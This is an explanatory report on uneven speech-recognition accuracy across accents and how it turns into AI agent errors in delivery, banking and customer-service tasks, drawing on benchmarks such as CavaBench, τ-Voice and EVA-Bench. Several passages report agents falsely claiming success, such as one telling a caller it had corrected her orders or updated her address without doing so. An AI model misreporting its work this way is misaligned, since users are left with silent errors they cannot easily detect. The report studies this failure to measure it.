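# Uneven reliability of AI agents across user groups and the burden of checking their work

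## How a component's error becomes an agent's error, and who is left to catch it

An AI agent carries out tasks for a user by taking actions in software, such as placing an order or moving money, whereas a chatbot would only answer. To do this, it depends on components that turn speech into text or read what is on a screen, and those components work better for some people than for others. *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks a voice assistant to send a package to fifteen Oak Street. Noise covers the number, the assistant mistakes it for fifty, and the package goes to the wrong house. An accent that the software handles badly could cause the same error. A bank customer's question about sixty days of spending also depends on the software getting one number right.

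How a misheard address reaches the delivery software depends on the assistant's design. In a cascade, a speech recogniser transcribes the request, a language model works from the transcript, and a synthesiser speaks the reply. To act, the language model issues a tool call, which is a structured command to other software with arguments such as a date, a name or an amount. Here the argument is "50 Oak Street", a well-formed address that the delivery software has no reason to reject, and a plain transcript doesn't show that "fifteen" was nearly as likely. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes some earlier dialogue systems that did pass on several candidate wordings. An audio-native model takes in sound directly, without a separate transcript, and can use cues of tone and timing that a transcript omits. However, its intermediate decisions are harder to inspect, according to *Voice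 Agents*. An engineer with a cascade can read the transcript and see that the mistake came in at the first step.

Engineers usually score speech recognition by word error rate (WER), the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. "Send a package to fifteen Oak Street" has seven words, so getting the number wrong gives a WER of 14%. Dropping the "a" gives the same WER but doesn't change where the package goes. Task completion, the share of tasks that end in the correct final state, is therefore a more informative measure for an agent. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) measures it in simulated customer-service calls by comparing the database after each call with a reference copy.

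The failed calls would have affected real customers in very different ways. The most common obstacle was authentication. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out letter by letter, and couldn't proceed without the correct ones. This is a visible failure, an error the user notices without checking, such as a refusal, a stall or a request to repeat. In another call, the agent said "I've updated your shipping address" but had made no tool call. This is a silent error, a wrong or incomplete result that the agent presents as if it were right. A customer who can't get past authentication knows she has to find another way, but one whose old address is still on file won't find out until her parcel fails to arrive, unless she checks. A user's oversight burden is the time, effort and outside help she needs to check, correct or redo what an agent has done.

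### Unequal speech recognition

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) is the usual reference for components that work less well for some groups. It tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of audio from interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers, using clips matched for age, gender and length. The average word error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. Every system made more errors for Black speakers, including Microsoft's, the best overall (27% against 15%), and Apple's, the worst (45% against 23%).

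These averages differ by a factor of less than two, but the gap is much wider among the worst transcripts. If a transcript with a WER above 50% is useless, then 23% of the Black speakers' clips produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers', a ratio of about fourteen. For an agent, though, a garbled transcript may be less dangerous than one with a single plausible word wrong, because the agent will often ask the speaker to repeat the first but act on the other without checking.

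The relative gap was about as wide on identical short phrases spoken by Black and white speakers. Koenecke and colleagues therefore blamed the acoustic models, the part of a recogniser that deals with sound, which they thought had been trained on too little audio from Black speakers. Region could also explain part of the result, because all the white speakers came from California and all the Black speakers from the eastern United States. However, error rates rose with the density of African American dialect features in a clip, and in Rochester, New York, where those features were rarest, Black speakers had error rates close to those of the white Californians.

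*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English, and found error rates for mainstream American speech that were often close to zero. The gap between the standard accent in each dataset and the accent with the highest average error rate shrank significantly over the period in only two of the eight datasets. Some of the newest systems still showed differences of 10 percentage points on scripted sentences and 20 on unscripted speech. Comparing against the worst accent maximizes the gap, and the newest system tested dates from November 2025, so models from 2026 may do better. But a newer component can also be much worse for particular users, which should worry anyone who runs an agent. On one test, the step from a version of OpenAI's Whisper to Meta's later MMS raised WER by 65 points for English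 speakers with a Nkore accent (Nkore is a Ugandan language). Developers could easily miss such an increase, because only 12 of the 61 evaluations in their own technical reports considered accent diversity.

Averages can mislead within a single dialect too. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, studied how two features of the dialect affected WER across 10,036 utterances. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", raised the WER of the whole utterance. Simplifying a final consonant cluster, so that "test" becomes "tes", had a relatively small effect on WER and mainly caused errors in the simplified word itself. If that word is a surname or a street, the agent gets a wrong argument even though the recogniser's WER is low. Larger or better-trained versions of a model lowered overall WER without consistently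 reducing the effect of either feature. Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026), in *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, found uneven accuracy in models that transcribe individual sounds, and warn that systems built on these models may inherit the disparities.

Koenecke and colleagues mention an employer who uses speech recognition to evaluate job interviews, as well as virtual assistants on mobile phones. The employer's software judges applicants, who never asked for its help. Research on algorithmic bias has mostly dealt with people in the applicants' position, such as borrowers, defendants or patients whose risk a hospital wants to predict. Uneven reliability across users affects people in the phone owner's position, because the agent acts on their behalf but does so less well than it would for somebody else.

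In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction, between "first-person" fairness towards the user and "third-person" fairness towards the people whom a system ranks. The researchers, at OpenAI, replayed the same ChatGPT requests under different user names and found no significant difference in answer quality by the gender or race that the names suggested. This is reassuring, but the method holds the wording of each request constant, so it does not test what happens when a speech recogniser mishears the user and changes the wording before it reaches the language model.

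### Six details in one request

The Oak Street delivery depended on one number. Changing a flight may take a surname, a booking code, two dates, a destination and an email address, and one wrong item can make the whole request fail. Suppose a task needs six details and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time. It then gets all six right in 0.98⁶, or 89%, of requests. If it gets each detail right 94% of the time for another user, it gets all six right in 0.94⁶, or 69%, of that user's requests.

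The gap between the two users has grown from four percentage points per detail to twenty per request. The relative gap has not grown, since the second user had three times the errors per detail and has a little under three times the failed requests (31% against 11%). But many people who can live with a service that fails one time in nine would give up on one that fails almost one time in three.

The multiplication assumes that the six errors are independent, but a bad line or an unfamiliar accent tends to cause several errors in the same call, so the same number of errors affects fewer calls. At 94% accuracy per detail, the share of fully correct requests could be anywhere from 64%, if no request contained more than one error, to 94%, if all six errors always occurred together. The estimate of 69% is therefore near the low end of the range.

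The calculation also leaves out the agent's chance to ask the user. Xu and colleagues call the point where a provisional interpretation becomes stored state, a plan or an executable request the "commitment boundary". One question can correct a wrong number before that point, but afterwards somebody has to cancel a delivery. An agent that reads the address back before ordering gives the user a chance to catch a mistake before the agent acts on it. If reading back corrected four in five misheard details, the 94% user's accuracy would rise to 98.8% per detail and 93% per request, which is better than the 89% per request that the user with more accurate recognition gets without read-back.

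The four-in-five figure is a guess, and probably too optimistic for the people who most need corrections to work, because a correction goes through the same recogniser that failed the first time. In Ray and colleagues' calls, spelling out a name often didn't help, and "fifteen" and "fifty" are easy to confuse in a correction too. Ivry and colleagues therefore score a request for clarification separately from a recovered task. If an agent sends a package to the wrong house, then cancels and reorders after the user corrects it, it has reached the goal, but they don't count it as a success. They also count the extra turns the user has to take. If an agent asks for clarification only when the recogniser has low confidence, most of those turns will probably fall on the speakers who are hardest to recognise.

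### Errors that nobody catches

What gets past confirmation lands with the user. A simple accounting, with invented numbers, shows how this last stage can widen a gap. For a given group of users, let e be the share of tasks in which the agent makes an error, v the share of those errors that are visible, and d the share of silent errors that the user detects. Then

uncaught errors = e × (1 − v) × (1 − d)

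Suppose group A has e = 10%, v = 50% and d = 60%, and group B has e = 20%, v = 50% and d = 30%.

| Per 1,000 tasks (illustrative) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 200 |
| Visible failures | 50 | 100 |
| Silent errors that users detect | 30 | 30 |
| Silent errors that nobody catches | 20 | 70 |

The uncaught rate is 2% for group A and 7% for group B, so a twofold gap in errors has become a 3.5-fold gap in uncaught errors. If group B caught the same share of errors as group A, its uncaught rate would be 4%. Anyone who monitors the agent through customers' corrections would miss this gap, because both groups report 30 silent errors per thousand tasks, as the third row shows.

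The share of errors that are visible matters as much as the other factors. If 80% of group B's errors were visible, its uncaught rate would fall to 2.8%, not far from group A's, but the agent would instead keep stalling when group B's members used it.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) provides a rough estimate of v. It sorted 1,730 failed runs from a text-based customer-service benchmark by the agent's closing message. In airline tasks, 45% of the failures ended with a claim of success and 38% with an admission or a handover. In retail the figures were 47% and 28%, with the remainder ambiguous. In telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently, only 3% ended with a false claim of success. A v of about 50% is therefore reasonable where only the agent can see the result, but probably much too low where the customer can see it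 too. Advani cautions that a single domain like telecom is not enough to establish the cause of the difference. Data from simulated customers also cannot show whether v differs between groups of real people.

Evidence on d comes from programming. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a planted defect that passed the automatic checks. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. With six beginners and seven advanced programmers, the exact figures mean little, but the gap is wider than the one between the 30% and 60% in the accounting. Confidence was a poor guide, since participants rated theirs at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases where they missed the defect.

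Programming skill is very different from accent or disability, but in each case d depends on the user's means of checking as well as on the agent. A blind user, for example, cannot check the agent's work by glancing at the screen as a sighted user can.

One of Dissanayake and colleagues' results complicates the formula. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Visible failures seem to make people more alert for a short while, so v and d may not be independent, and a group that sees more stalls might also detect more silent errors. These samples are too small to rely on.

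Catching an agent's errors takes time. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked twelve employees of a large technology firm to judge answers from an agent that browses the web. The employees recognised 39% to 65% of the wrong answers and spent five to nine minutes on each, depending on how the interface summarised the agent's work. The display that helped them catch the most wrong answers was also the slowest to use.

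Users who noticed an error did not always get the right answer, either. In an earlier round of the same research, the agent could not find the price of a child's aquarium ticket and estimated it in six runs. Three of the six users noticed, but none of those three got the correct total. All of these people had experience with agents and used software with a professional's ease. Each check takes five to nine minutes, so a user whom the agent often mishears may do better to make the booking herself.

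## A bank's voice assistant and British accents

Cora, the British bank NatWest's digital assistant, handled 12.9 million conversations with retail customers in 2025, according to NatWest Group's *tech data and AI*. The bank has since begun testing a feature that answers customers' questions about their own spending. It aimed to reach 25,000 customers by the end of March 2026 and planned to experiment with spoken conversation later in the year, according to NatWest Group's *Being a trusted partner for tomorrow's banking through technology*. By October the bank was working with the chip company Nvidia on speech recognition that handles regional accents better, according to Faridi's *NatWest And Nvidia Enhance AI Spending Tools To Improve UX* (2026).

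NatWest's researchers have also measured how much accents matter for such an assistant. In *Mind the Accent Gap*, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) drew up 200 questions about personal finances, had 90 people each read at least twenty of them aloud in quiet surroundings, and kept 2,919 recordings, a collection they call CavaBench. The speakers described their accents in 76 ways, which the researchers sorted into four groups of roughly 20 to 26 people: Scottish, Southern English, non-British and "other British", which combines speakers from Northern Ireland, Wales, Yorkshire, Manchester and the Midlands. The researchers also made degraded copies of the recordings, with added noise, other voices, echo or the sound of a poor telephone line, to test how well the assistant would work outside a quiet room.

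The assistant they tested is a cascade, in which a speech recogniser transcribes the question and Gemma 4, a language model from Google, turns the transcript into a tool call for looking up transactions. (The assistant in NatWest's app uses OpenAI's models, so the results don't describe what customers get today.) The tool call has five fields: the quantity to calculate, the time period, any filter such as a merchant's name, how to group the results, and anything to compare them with. For "How much have I spent at Tesco last year?", the quantity should be total spending, the filter Tesco and the period last year, with the other two fields empty.

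Haq and colleagues count a call as correct only if all five fields match a reference call. If errors were independent, 95% accuracy per field would make 77% of calls correct, close to the 78% average for clean recordings. *τ-Elicitation* (2026), a test of voice agents that collect details from callers, uses the same rule. In calls with three fields, the agents got 75% of the individual fields right but all three in only 53% of calls. With independent errors, they would have got all three right in 42% of calls, so some of the errors evidently clustered in the same calls.

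The rule is stricter than some customers would be. A customer who gets an unrequested monthly breakdown still has the right total, but a wrong merchant or time period gives her the answer to a different question.

### Error rates by accent

The table shows the WER of eight of the eleven configurations that Haq and colleagues tested, averaged over six sound conditions. These averages are much higher than the WER for clean recordings, which was 6.0% across the models. The harshest condition, which imitated poor devices and surroundings, had a WER of 28.6%.

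| WER (%) | Non-British | Other British | Scottish | Southern English | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR, whole recordings | 10.2 | 11.1 | 11.4 | 11.8 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-ASR, one-second chunks | 12.8 | 13.3 | 22.2 | 12.9 | 9.4 |
| Cohere | 14.5 | 16.1 | 14.8 | 15.8 | 1.6 |
| Whisper Turbo | 14.9 | 17.8 | 16.1 | 18.2 | 3.3 |
| Parakeet | 16.2 | 18.2 | 15.5 | 16.7 | 2.7 |
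| Parakeet, fine-tuned | 16.6 | 17.1 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 1.7 |
| Nemotron | 18.1 | 19.7 | 17.4 | 17.4 | 2.3 |
| Nemotron, fine-tuned | 16.6 | 16.7 | 15.2 | 15.8 | 1.5 |

Qwen3-ASR, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had a WER of 22.2% for Scottish speakers and about 13% for everyone else when the researchers fed it audio in one-second chunks. The model normally works on whole recordings, but a live assistant has to start transcribing before the customer has finished speaking, and the chunks imitate this. With whole recordings, Qwen3-ASR had the lowest WER of any model and performed almost equally well for Scottish and Southern English speakers. Chunking raised its WER by nearly eleven percentage points for Scottish speakers and by between one and three points for the other groups. Haq and colleagues don't explain the difference, but a bank can't assume that a model's accent results on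 whole recordings will hold once it runs the model live.

Apart from that configuration, Scottish speakers did fairly well. They had a lower WER than the Southern English speakers in eight of the eleven configurations. The "other British" group usually had the most word errors, and with every model it had the fewest correct tool calls in most sound conditions. The researchers attribute this to the group's mix of accents. But the group has about twenty speakers, from Belfast to the Midlands, so the bank can't tell from its average which accents to worry about.

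Most of the other gaps are only two or three points, which isn't much for groups of this size, because individuals differ so widely. Wormald and Harrington (2026), in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features*, ran a version of Whisper on conversations with thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester. Nine had a WER between 6% and 8.5%, but the full range was 3% to 32%. They blamed regional accent for the errors of only one of the three men with the worst transcripts. The man with a WER of 32% spoke fast, articulated loosely and often broke off in the middle of words. If the others in a group of twenty averaged 7%, one speaker like him would raise the group's WER by more than a point. Haq and colleagues give no margins of error, and different volunteers could easily have changed the order of the groups in most rows of the table.

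NatWest also fine-tuned two of Nvidia's models, training them further on its own data, which consisted of financial questions in various British accents with telephone-style noise. Nemotron, a model designed for live transcription, improved for every group, and most for "other British" speakers, whose WER fell from 19.7% to 16.7%. Its share of correct tool calls rose from 66.5% to 67.9%. The gap between groups also narrowed for Parakeet, the other model, but partly because WER rose by almost half a point for non-British speakers while falling by about a point for "other British" speakers. Parakeet's share of correct tool calls didn't improve. Haq and colleagues conclude that the accent gap comes from training data rather than from a model's design. Nemotron's results fit that conclusion, but the same data did little for Parakeet. Narrowing the gap is also a poor target by itself, since a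 model can do so by getting worse for the group it served best.

### From the transcript to the tool call

Configurations with higher word error rates produced fewer correct tool calls, with a correlation of −0.93 (−1 would be a perfect straight line). Word error rate is therefore a decent guide for a bank choosing between recognisers. The correlation is about as strong within three of the accent groups, from −0.87 to −0.98, but it is only −0.29 for Scottish speakers.

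The chunked version of Qwen3-ASR is largely responsible. With only eleven points, one outlier can greatly weaken a correlation, and this one combines a very high Scottish WER with far more correct tool calls than that WER would predict. Most of the model's errors were filler that it added to the transcript. For example, if a recogniser turns the Tesco question into "Um, so how much have I spent at Tesco, um, last year, yeah", the four extra words in a nine-word question give a WER of 44%, yet the tool call should still be correct. In its worst condition, with other voices in the background, the chunked model had a WER of 49.8% but still led to correct tool calls for 67% of the questions. The study's most alarming accent figure therefore probably overstates the harm to Scottish customers.

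Word error rate can also understate harm. With the fine-tuned versions of Nemotron, Scottish speakers had a lower word error rate than Southern English speakers but slightly fewer correct tool calls.

The recognisers got some words wrong far more often than others. When a speaker named one common British retailer, the transcript contained the name only 56% of the time. The recognisers omitted it in 24% of cases and produced one of 197 variants in the rest. They transcribed "last quarter" correctly in 43% of cases, left it out in 37%, and in 19% replaced it with a label such as "Q1", which may not be the quarter the customer meant. They got numbers of days right 86% to 98% of the time. These percentages seem to pool many models and sound conditions, so they overstate the errors a customer in a quiet room would face. Even on clean recordings, the assistant got the time period wrong more often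 than any other field. The time period was wrong in a third of the incorrect calls, while the quantity to calculate was wrong in less than 1%.

Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, isolated the effect of word type by editing correct transcripts of 210 requests, which observations like these can't quite do because bad transcripts contain other errors too. In "Set the temperature to 22", for example, they changed either "the" to "a" or "22" to "32". Either edit gives the same WER. Changing a function word such as "the" lowered the share of correct tool calls by 2.9 percentage points. Changing a name lowered it by 17.1 points, a number by 21.9, and a negation such as "not" by 25.7. The order was the same with a second language model. Both models were small and some generations old, and a newer one might well recover from more of the edits, but no model can infer from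 the text alone that "32" should have been "22".

The edited transcripts give developers a stronger reason to count errors in key words separately than *EVA-Bench* (2026), another test of voice agents, does. WER was the same across the edited transcripts, but the damage differed nearly tenfold. In *EVA-Bench*, cascades that transcribed more of the key names and codes correctly also completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.93. That is no stronger than the correlation with ordinary WER in CavaBench, so it doesn't show that developers should count errors in key words instead of all words.

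Speech recognition doesn't cause every wrong call, either. On clean recordings, 21.9% of the calls in CavaBench were wrong, and 19% were still wrong with the best recogniser. Haq and colleagues don't report a score for perfect transcripts, so some of those errors may come from the language model. In Wang and colleagues' test, the main language model got 18% of requests wrong even when given the correct text.

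### An abstention and a wrong total

The Tesco question shows a failure that the customer can see. A speaker in the "other British" group asked "How much have I spent at Tesco last year?", and the recogniser produced "Hi Monte Santesco last year". Only two of the nine words were transcribed correctly, a WER of 78%. The language model could still have filled in the time period, but the transcript contained no recognisable merchant and no sign that the question was about spending. The model abstained, meaning it made no tool call. The customer gets no answer, knows that something went wrong, and can repeat the question or type it.

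The error in a question about the last 60 days of spending was much harder to notice. The recognisers tended to confuse "sixty" with "sixteen" or "six". In a ten-word question such as "How much have I spent in the last sixty days?", that is a WER of 10%. If the transcript says "sixteen", the language model receives a clear question and enters 16 days as the time period. The bank's software would then add up 16 days of transactions, and the assistant would report the total without expressing any doubt. A customer who spends £30 a day would hear £480 instead of £1,800. She asked because she didn't know the total, so she has little to compare the answer with and may plan next month's budget around this silent error.

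By WER, the Tesco transcript is almost eight times worse. For the customer it is the better of the two.

Abstaining also leaves some answerable questions unanswered. Another speaker said "List purchases over £600 in the last 90 days", and the transcript read "This purchase is over six hundred pounds in the last ninety days". Both numbers were correct, but the command was missing, and the language model abstained again. A person would have guessed what the speaker wanted. A model more willing to guess would have answered this question correctly, but with "Santesco" it might sometimes have returned the figures for the wrong shop.

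Abstentions made up 16% of the wrong results on clean recordings, with about 35 abstentions and 184 other errors per thousand questions. If abstentions are the only visible failures, then v, the visible share of errors, is about 16%, far below the roughly half that Advani's airline and retail tasks suggested. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because a customer can often see at once that the assistant has grouped her spending wrongly. Haq and colleagues don't break the abstentions down by accent, so v could differ between the groups in either direction.

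A reply that repeats the period, such as "You spent £480 in the last 16 days", could show customers the 60-day error. CavaBench scores only the tool call, so it doesn't measure how many customers would notice.

A stronger language model is a less promising remedy. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) played noisy spoken questions to a recogniser and passed the transcripts to four language models. In Korean, one wrong character can turn a question about the Qing dynasty into one about the "first" dynasty. In the heaviest noise, all four models kept about two thirds of the score they had reached with the correct text, although some had started with much higher scores than others. Telling the models that the question might contain transcription errors hardly affected two of them and made the other two worse. These were fairly small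 models, and a current one would probably correct "Santesco" to Tesco, but nothing about "sixteen days" would signal an error.

The app could also show the customer its transcript before it answers, though she may not notice the errors. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) found that 26.5% of the substituted words and phrases in the transcripts from Bradford and Leicester changed the meaning while still making sense and sounding like what the speaker had said. "You can do Urdu in Bradford", for instance, became "You can do it in Brazil". The researchers, who are trained in phonetics, missed several errors themselves in their first rounds of checking. A customer should do better, because she would be checking her own ten-word question rather than five minutes of somebody else's conversation.

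### Read questions and real ones

The CavaBench speakers read their questions from a prompt. Real customers hesitate and start again, and they may not know what the bank calls what they want. According to Harrington and colleagues, the best recogniser on a public leaderboard has a WER of about 2% on read speech and 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech. Errors would therefore probably be more common with real customers than in the clean recordings, and the extra errors could affect some customers more than others. In the conversations from Bradford and Leicester, the recogniser correctly transcribed 93% of the "uh"s and "um"s but at most 56% of broken-off or repeated words, so customers who often restart words would be at a particular disadvantage.

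Because all the questions come from one bank, the results also depend on what its customers ask and on how its tool call divides a question into fields. The questions are all requests for information, not instructions to move money, so the worst direct result is a wrong figure. In a payment, the same confusion between "sixty" and "sixteen" would send the wrong amount, although a bank would normally ask for confirmation first. Spending questions usually have no such step, and a customer who doubts the answer has to go through two months of transactions and add them up herself.

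## Accented callers in simulated customer-service calls

Speakers in CavaBench read single questions aloud, and the assistant had one chance to understand each. A customer-service call contains many more details, but the agent can ask the caller to repeat or spell them. Two experiments from 2026 changed the caller's accent and measured whether the agent completed the whole task. In both, how much an accent reduced task completion varied greatly between systems. Their results for audio-native models conflict.

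### One difficulty at a time

Ray and colleagues, most of whom work at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, replaced human customers with a language model that plays the caller. The model receives a scenario and writes the caller's lines, including "um"s and false starts. A speech synthesiser from ElevenLabs reads each line in a chosen voice, and other software compresses the sound as a telephone would. The caller volunteers little information and will repeat herself once or twice. She spells out names and email addresses when the agent asks, and the agents are instructed to ask.

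In one call, a customer named Mei Patel wants an easier jigsaw puzzle for her child and thinks she mistyped her address. To pass, the agent has to correct the address on two orders and in her profile, and exchange the puzzle. Google's agent first looked her up under an email address it had invented. After she spelled her name, it found her account and corrected her profile, then falsely told her that it had corrected the orders too. It offered her a 500-piece puzzle and she accepted, but it never made the exchange. The agent made only one of the four changes in the reference database. There is no partial credit, so the call counts the same as one in which the agent never found her account.

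Ray and colleagues used 114 retail tasks like this one to find out which features of a real phone call hurt the models' performance most. They tested audio-native models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, first on clean calls with American voices and then with one difficulty added at a time. "Noise" includes muffled speech and dropouts as well as background sounds. "Turn-taking" covers callers who interrupt, cough, murmur "mm-hmm" or speak to somebody else in the room.

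| Retail tasks completed (%) | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean calls | 45 | 71 | 48 | 55 |
| Noise added | 40 | 67 | 46 | 51 |
| Accents added | 44 | 60 | 30 | 44 |
| Turn-taking added | 33 | 57 | 52 | 47 |
| All three added | 30 | 45 | 39 | 38 |

Before rounding, accents cut completion by 10 points on average, turn-taking by 7 and noise by 4. Accents had the largest average effect only because of xAI, whose agent lost 18 points with accents and gained 4 with turn-taking. OpenAI's agent lost 11 points with accents and 14 with turn-taking, while Google's lost 1 point with accents and 11 with turn-taking.

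The 18-point loss may be an overestimate. xAI's agent completed 30% of the tasks with accents alone but 39% when noise and interruptions were added. Ray and colleagues suggest that the other difficulties partly compensated for the accents, but street noise seems unlikely to help. Each percentage point represents only about one call in this test, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

Google's agent had the smallest accent gap but completed only 44% of tasks for callers with accents, the second-lowest rate. OpenAI's completed 60% despite its 11-point gap, so a company that chose the agent with the smallest gap would have served these callers worse. GPT-5 completed 81% of the same retail tasks when customers wrote to it, which suggests that Google's customers lost far more by phoning than by having an accent.

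Two annotators reviewed 48 failed calls to find out what went wrong. The calls involved tasks that most of the agents had completed on clean calls but not with all the difficulties combined. The annotators traced 16 failures to misheard speech and another 16 to faulty reasoning, such as changing the wrong item or losing track of a request. Only five were the simulated caller's fault. Some agents stopped responding after several failed attempts at authentication. The sample mixes accents with noise and interruptions, so it can't show how accents alone cause failures, but better speech recognition would probably not have prevented all of these failures.

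A more basic problem with the accent figures is that the callers differed in more than accent. Ray and colleagues gave the synthesiser a written description of each caller. The clean calls use a calm man from the American Midwest and an irritable suburban woman. The accented calls use five other people: a man from Dhaka, a woman from Sichuan, a Senegalese man with a strong French accent, a woman from Maharashtra in India, and a woman in her early eighties whose description mentions no accent. The man from Dhaka speaks slowly and sounds far from the phone, while the Senegalese man is hurried and slightly annoyed.

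The 10-point loss is therefore how much worse the results were for these five callers than for the first two. The distant voice probably makes accents look more harmful than they are, and the elderly woman may make them look less harmful. Ray and colleagues call the accent results "indicative rather than definitive" because the voices are synthetic.

### Twelve systems and a French accent

*EVA-Bench*, from the business-software company ServiceNow, keeps the simulated caller's goal and personality the same and changes only the voice, from ordinary English to French-accented English. Each accent has a male and a female voice. The callers rebook flights, deal with a hospital's personnel department or ask a company's IT desk for help, and they often read out long codes and licence numbers. An automated judge checks the caller's speech, and the researchers rerun any call in which the caller garbles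 an important detail. The accent test covered 90 scenarios, with three calls for each.

Seven of the twelve systems are cascades and the other five are audio-native. Three of these are speech-to-speech models, which take in and produce sound. The other two are hybrids, which take in sound but output text that a separate synthesiser converts to speech. With ordinary voices, the best cascade and the best speech-to-speech model each completed 74% of tasks, and the worst of each kind completed about 34%.

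| Change in tasks completed (percentage points) | French accent | Coffee-shop noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cascades** (recogniser and language model) | | | |
| Scribe, Gemini 3 Flash | −0.1 | −1.6 | −4.5 |
| Parakeet, Gemma 4 31B | −3.3 | −5.9 | −6.2 |
| Ink-Whisper, Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.9 | +0.2 | −18.3 |
| Nova-3, GPT-5.4 mini | −12.1 | −18.7 | −31.3 |
| Whisper, Qwen3.5 27B | −12.8 | −19.5 | −22.8 |
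| Nova-3, GPT-5.4 | −14.4 | −19.9 | −31.4 |
| Cohere, Gemma 4 26B | −17.6 | −7.2 | −14.6 |
| **Hybrids** | | | |
| Ultravox | −1.9 | −0.4 | −9.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −15.2 | −0.4 | −10.4 |
| **Speech-to-speech models** | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | −0.7 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | +4.1 | −5.5 | −9.2 |
| GPT-Realtime-mini | −3.9 | −4.3 | −3.2 |

The accent lowered the cascades' accuracy by 10 points on average and by between 17 and 18 points in the worst-hit system. That system had completed only 34% of tasks with ordinary voices, so it lost roughly half of its successes. Accent and noise together lowered the cascades' accuracy by between 18 and 19 points on average. The speech-to-speech models showed no significant loss of accuracy from the accent alone. With noise added, they lost about 5 points on average, and GPT-Realtime-1.5's loss of 9 points was statistically significant.

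Individual systems did not all follow these averages, which suggest that a company with accented customers should buy an audio-native system. The accent barely lowered the scores of two cascades, but it lowered one audio-native hybrid's score by 15 points. That hybrid used Gemini 3 Flash to process the callers' audio directly. The cascade with the smallest loss used the same model with transcripts from Scribe, a recogniser made by ElevenLabs, and its score did not fall.

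The comparison is imperfect because the two systems used different voice software and reasoning settings. It may also favour Scribe. ElevenLabs made both the recogniser and the callers' voices, and Scribe may transcribe those synthetic voices more accurately than it would transcribe real French speakers. Even so, a separate transcript is evidently no handicap if the recogniser is good enough.

Two other cascades share a recogniser, Nova-3, but have different language models. With ordinary voices, the one with GPT-5.4 completed 61% of tasks and the one with GPT-5.4 mini 47%. Both lost nearly the same amount in all three conditions, including 31 points each with accent and noise combined. The stronger language model helped callers in general but did not make the system more robust to accents. Similarly, in Jung and Choi's Korean experiment, strong and weak language models kept about the same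 share of their scores when the transcripts got worse.

The recogniser's accuracy on names and codes seems to matter a good deal, as it correlated at 0.93 with task completion across the seven cascades. Cascades whose recognisers got fewer than 70% of these details right completed 37% of tasks on average, compared with 60% for the rest. The two most accurate recognisers, Scribe and Parakeet, are also in the two cascades that the accent barely affected. A recogniser's accuracy on key details in clear speech might therefore give a buyer a rough idea of how well it handles accents, although six recognisers are too few to establish a rule.

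### Wrong words or silence

Misheard words may not explain all of the cascades' losses, because some of these systems also failed to speak when they should have. Even with ordinary voices and no noise, five of the seven cascades left between 11% and 37% of their calls unfinished, nearly always because the agent went silent. This often happened after the caller gave a short answer such as "Yes, that's correct". The other two cascades left fewer than 3% of their calls unfinished, and the speech-to-speech models fewer than 5%.

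The five cascades that often went silent are the same five whose scores fell by 11 points or more with the French accent. The accent also lowered their turn-taking scores, which measure whether the agent replies at the right moment. Some accented callers may therefore have failed to complete their task because the agent went silent, even if it would have understood every code. The recogniser could still have caused the silence, for example if it returned no text for a short "yes" and the agent kept waiting.

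Silence is at least a noticeable failure, but a misheard code that happens to match another valid record may cause an error that goes unnoticed. *EVA-Bench* doesn't report how the accent changed the relative frequency of these two failures.

The silences also complicate the comparison between cascades and audio-native models. With ordinary voices, the cascade with Nova-3 and GPT-5.4 authenticated 85% of callers, compared with 93% for the best speech-to-speech model. Among calls that ran to the end, both authenticated 94%. Much of the speech-to-speech model's apparent advantage in hearing callers may therefore come from better timing. A developer could perhaps fix the cascade's timing without replacing the recogniser or the language model. *EVA-Bench* left each system's turn-detection software on its default settings.

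An agent can complete a task and still make mistakes during the call. GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed 74% of tasks with ordinary voices, but only 47% of its calls also passed the checks for following company policy and reading details aloud correctly. In one call, it read back a ten-digit identification number with only nine digits. The error didn't affect the database, but a caller who wrote the number down would have the wrong number and nothing to check it against.

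### One model with two results

The two experiments disagree about only one audio-native model, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5. With accented callers, its score fell 11 points in Ray and colleagues' retail calls but rose 4 points in *EVA-Bench*. Chance could account for some of this 15-point difference, since neither figure is precise to within a few points. Google's speech-to-speech models lost about a point to accents in both experiments. The results for xAI and the hybrids can't be compared, because *EVA-Bench* didn't test xAI and Ray and colleagues tested only speech-to-speech models.

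The accents themselves are the most obvious explanation for the rest. A model that handles a French accent well may still do poorly with a Bengali or Sichuanese one, and only one of Ray and colleagues' five callers sounds French. The differences in pace, mood and distance from the phone could also have lowered the retail score. *EVA-Bench* criticises the earlier test for changing accent and personality together.

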